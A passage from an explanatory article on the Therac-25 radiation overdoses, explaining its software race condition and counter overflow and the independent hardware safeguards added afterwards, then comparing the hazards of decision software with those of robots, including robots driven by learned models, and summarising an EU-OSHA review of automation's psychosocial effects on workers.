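|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 150–200 Gy, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 130–170 Gy | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Needed skin grafts; minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 165–250 Gy | Became paralysed; died after five months |
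| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 40 Gy, perhaps 250 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 80–100 Gy | Died in April from complications |

The first patient told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator told it to proceed, and did so again each time it paused. The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, so the machine displayed "no dose" after delivering far more than the normal dose of about 2 Gy.

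Operators had learned to ignore such pauses. At one clinic, the machine reported a low dose rate about 40 times on some days. The operator in Tyler testified that she understood from her training that an overdose was virtually impossible.

### Eight seconds to change an X to an E

Both patients in Tyler should have received electrons. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". Leveson and Turner, drawing on AECL's description, explain that the program ran several tasks at once, which exchanged information through shared values in memory.

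1. The operator typed "x", filled in the rest and reached the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task marked the entry as complete.
2. The set-up task loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen.
4. The set-up task should have detected the change and started again. But it waited for the magnets in several short delays and checked for changes only while a certain flag was on. The program turned this flag off at the end of the first delay, so it missed any later change.
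5. When the magnets were ready, the entry was still marked as complete. The set-up task moved on, with the beam settings still at X-ray.
6. Another task read the corrected mode and turned the turntable to the electron position. Apparently, nothing in the program checked whether the turntable matched the beam.

The screen showed the correct treatment and the words "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain.

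The fault caused an overdose only when the operator typed quickly. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident, and after the first accident AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54. AECL could reproduce it only after Hager told the company to type faster.

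AECL's first remedy was to have clinics remove the cap of the "up" key and tape over the switch beneath it. It then changed the program to keep the flag on until all the magnets were ready, and added a check that the cursor was still at the bottom of the screen.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

The Therac-20 had the same software fault. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it, then stopped for months. The physicist there, Frank Borger, heard about the accidents at Tyler and experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing. He found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the software fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits had prevented the beam from turning on, so for years the potentially fatal fault had only blown fuses and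 tripped breakers.

AECL reused some of the Therac-20's code in the Therac-25. The older machine's good record was partly due to hardware circuits that the new one lacked, and these circuits had also hidden the fault.

AECL had several chances to add an independent safeguard. After the Hamilton accident, the company suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it couldn't reproduce the problem. It changed how the computer read the switches and claimed the machine was now safer "by at least five orders of magnitude". The clinic's consultant and Canada's radiation regulator asked for a separate device to check the turntable's position, but AECL didn't install one at the time.

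The January 1987 overdose in Yakima, which Leveson and Turner also describe, had a different cause. Before a treatment, the program repeatedly ran a set-up test and added 1 to a counter each time. It checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" on such a pass, while the mirror was still in the beam's path. If operators press the button at random moments, this happens about once in 256 attempts. AECL fixed the error by having the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1.

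Both faults were implementation errors, since no requirement called for a beam that didn't match the turntable. Leveson and Turner consider this unusual, because most computer-related accidents up to 1993 had come from gaps in the requirements. But the Therac-25 also had a requirements error. Nothing required a guard that would still work if the software was wrong, so correcting one fault left patients exposed to the next.

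In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment with the machine. The final repairs included a circuit that detected a single pulse of excessive radiation and shut off the beam independently of the software. Previously the machine had needed three high readings, which took 0.3 seconds, before it shut off the beam. An FDA official doubted that anyone could find every fault in the program, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

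The new circuit worked because the overdoses were so extreme. A device that cuts off any treatment at 10 Gy per session would have limited at least five of the six Therac-25 overdoses. It would not have helped the patient in Panama who received 3.8 Gy a session instead of 2, because 3.8 Gy is well below the cutoff. Recognising that dose as wrong required knowing the patient's prescription.

### Effects on the people who work with the machines

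Automation also affects workers who never have an accident. In *Cognitive automation*, a research review for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), Rosen, Donoghue and colleagues (2022) found that most of the risks of automating mental tasks are psychosocial, meaning they concern people's state of mind and their relations at work.

Workers may fear for their jobs, trust the system too much or too little, and lose skills they no longer practise, including moral judgment if a program takes over decisions that used to require it. Some lose control over how they work. For example, delivery drivers who used to plan their own routes now follow routes set by an algorithm. In care work, staff may spend more time responding to alerts and less time with patients.

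The main benefit reported in the literature is less stress and mental effort, but Rosen and colleagues caution that few researchers have examined this effect in depth. Workers who save time may receive more tasks. The physical benefits were mostly side effects, and the clearest was that there might be fewer traffic accidents.

The main hope for robots that do physical work is that they will continue to take over dangerous jobs. Layne adds that they can also spare people repetitive and monotonous work, but bring a new risk of injury. A robot can prevent a back injury but also crush a hand, whereas decision software is more likely to change how much of the job is left to the worker. The EU-OSHA review acknowledges that this contrast partly reflects what it set out to study. Factory robots can also make people afraid of losing their jobs.

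### Robots that also decide

One objection to this comparison is that robots also run on software. Rosen and colleagues classify driving as a task with prominent physical parts, in which the AI mainly takes over perception and then triggers a physical response such as braking. Safety guards may also depend on software. ISO 10218 includes software-based limits on a robot's movement, and Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, her 30-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

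This distinction is harder to draw for robots guided by learned models. Companies developing them in 2025 and 2026 train a model to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "clear the table", into movements, so nobody writes a path for the arm in advance. NIOSH's count can't show how dangerous such robots are, because it ends in 2017 and most of its cases appear to involve traditional industrial robots.

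Several of the differences in the table between robots and decision programs disappear for a robot of this kind that fetches things for an elderly person at home. Its worst faults may come from training rather than wear, and every robot with the same model will share them. A fence is useless because the robot has to hand things to people. Cutting the power may not be safe either, since a two-legged robot can fall on somebody when its motors stop.

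The physical safeguards still protect against physical harm. A limit on force reduces the injury whether a programmer made a mistake or the model mistook an arm for a table leg. The limit should be separate from the model, or a single fault could disable both. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) lists healthcare, service and household robots among those that ISO 10218 leaves out, so the standard doesn't settle the details for this robot.

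Limiting a robot's force does not prevent it from handing over the wrong medicine. The bottle weighs the same and the movement looks correct, so the error is as hard to see as a wrong dose on a screen. Preventing it requires checking the decision, such as by scanning the label and comparing it with the prescription.

The two kinds of hazard therefore differ in how they cause harm, and one robot may present both. Engineers can often measure harmful force or energy and set a limit on it without knowing what the machine was trying to do. To guard against a plausible but wrong choice, somebody first has to define the right one.

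Software that makes decisions can also harm people who are not near a machine. A program that ranks patients can do so in every hospital that uses it, whereas a robot can crush only people within its reach, even if thousands of other robots have the same fault.
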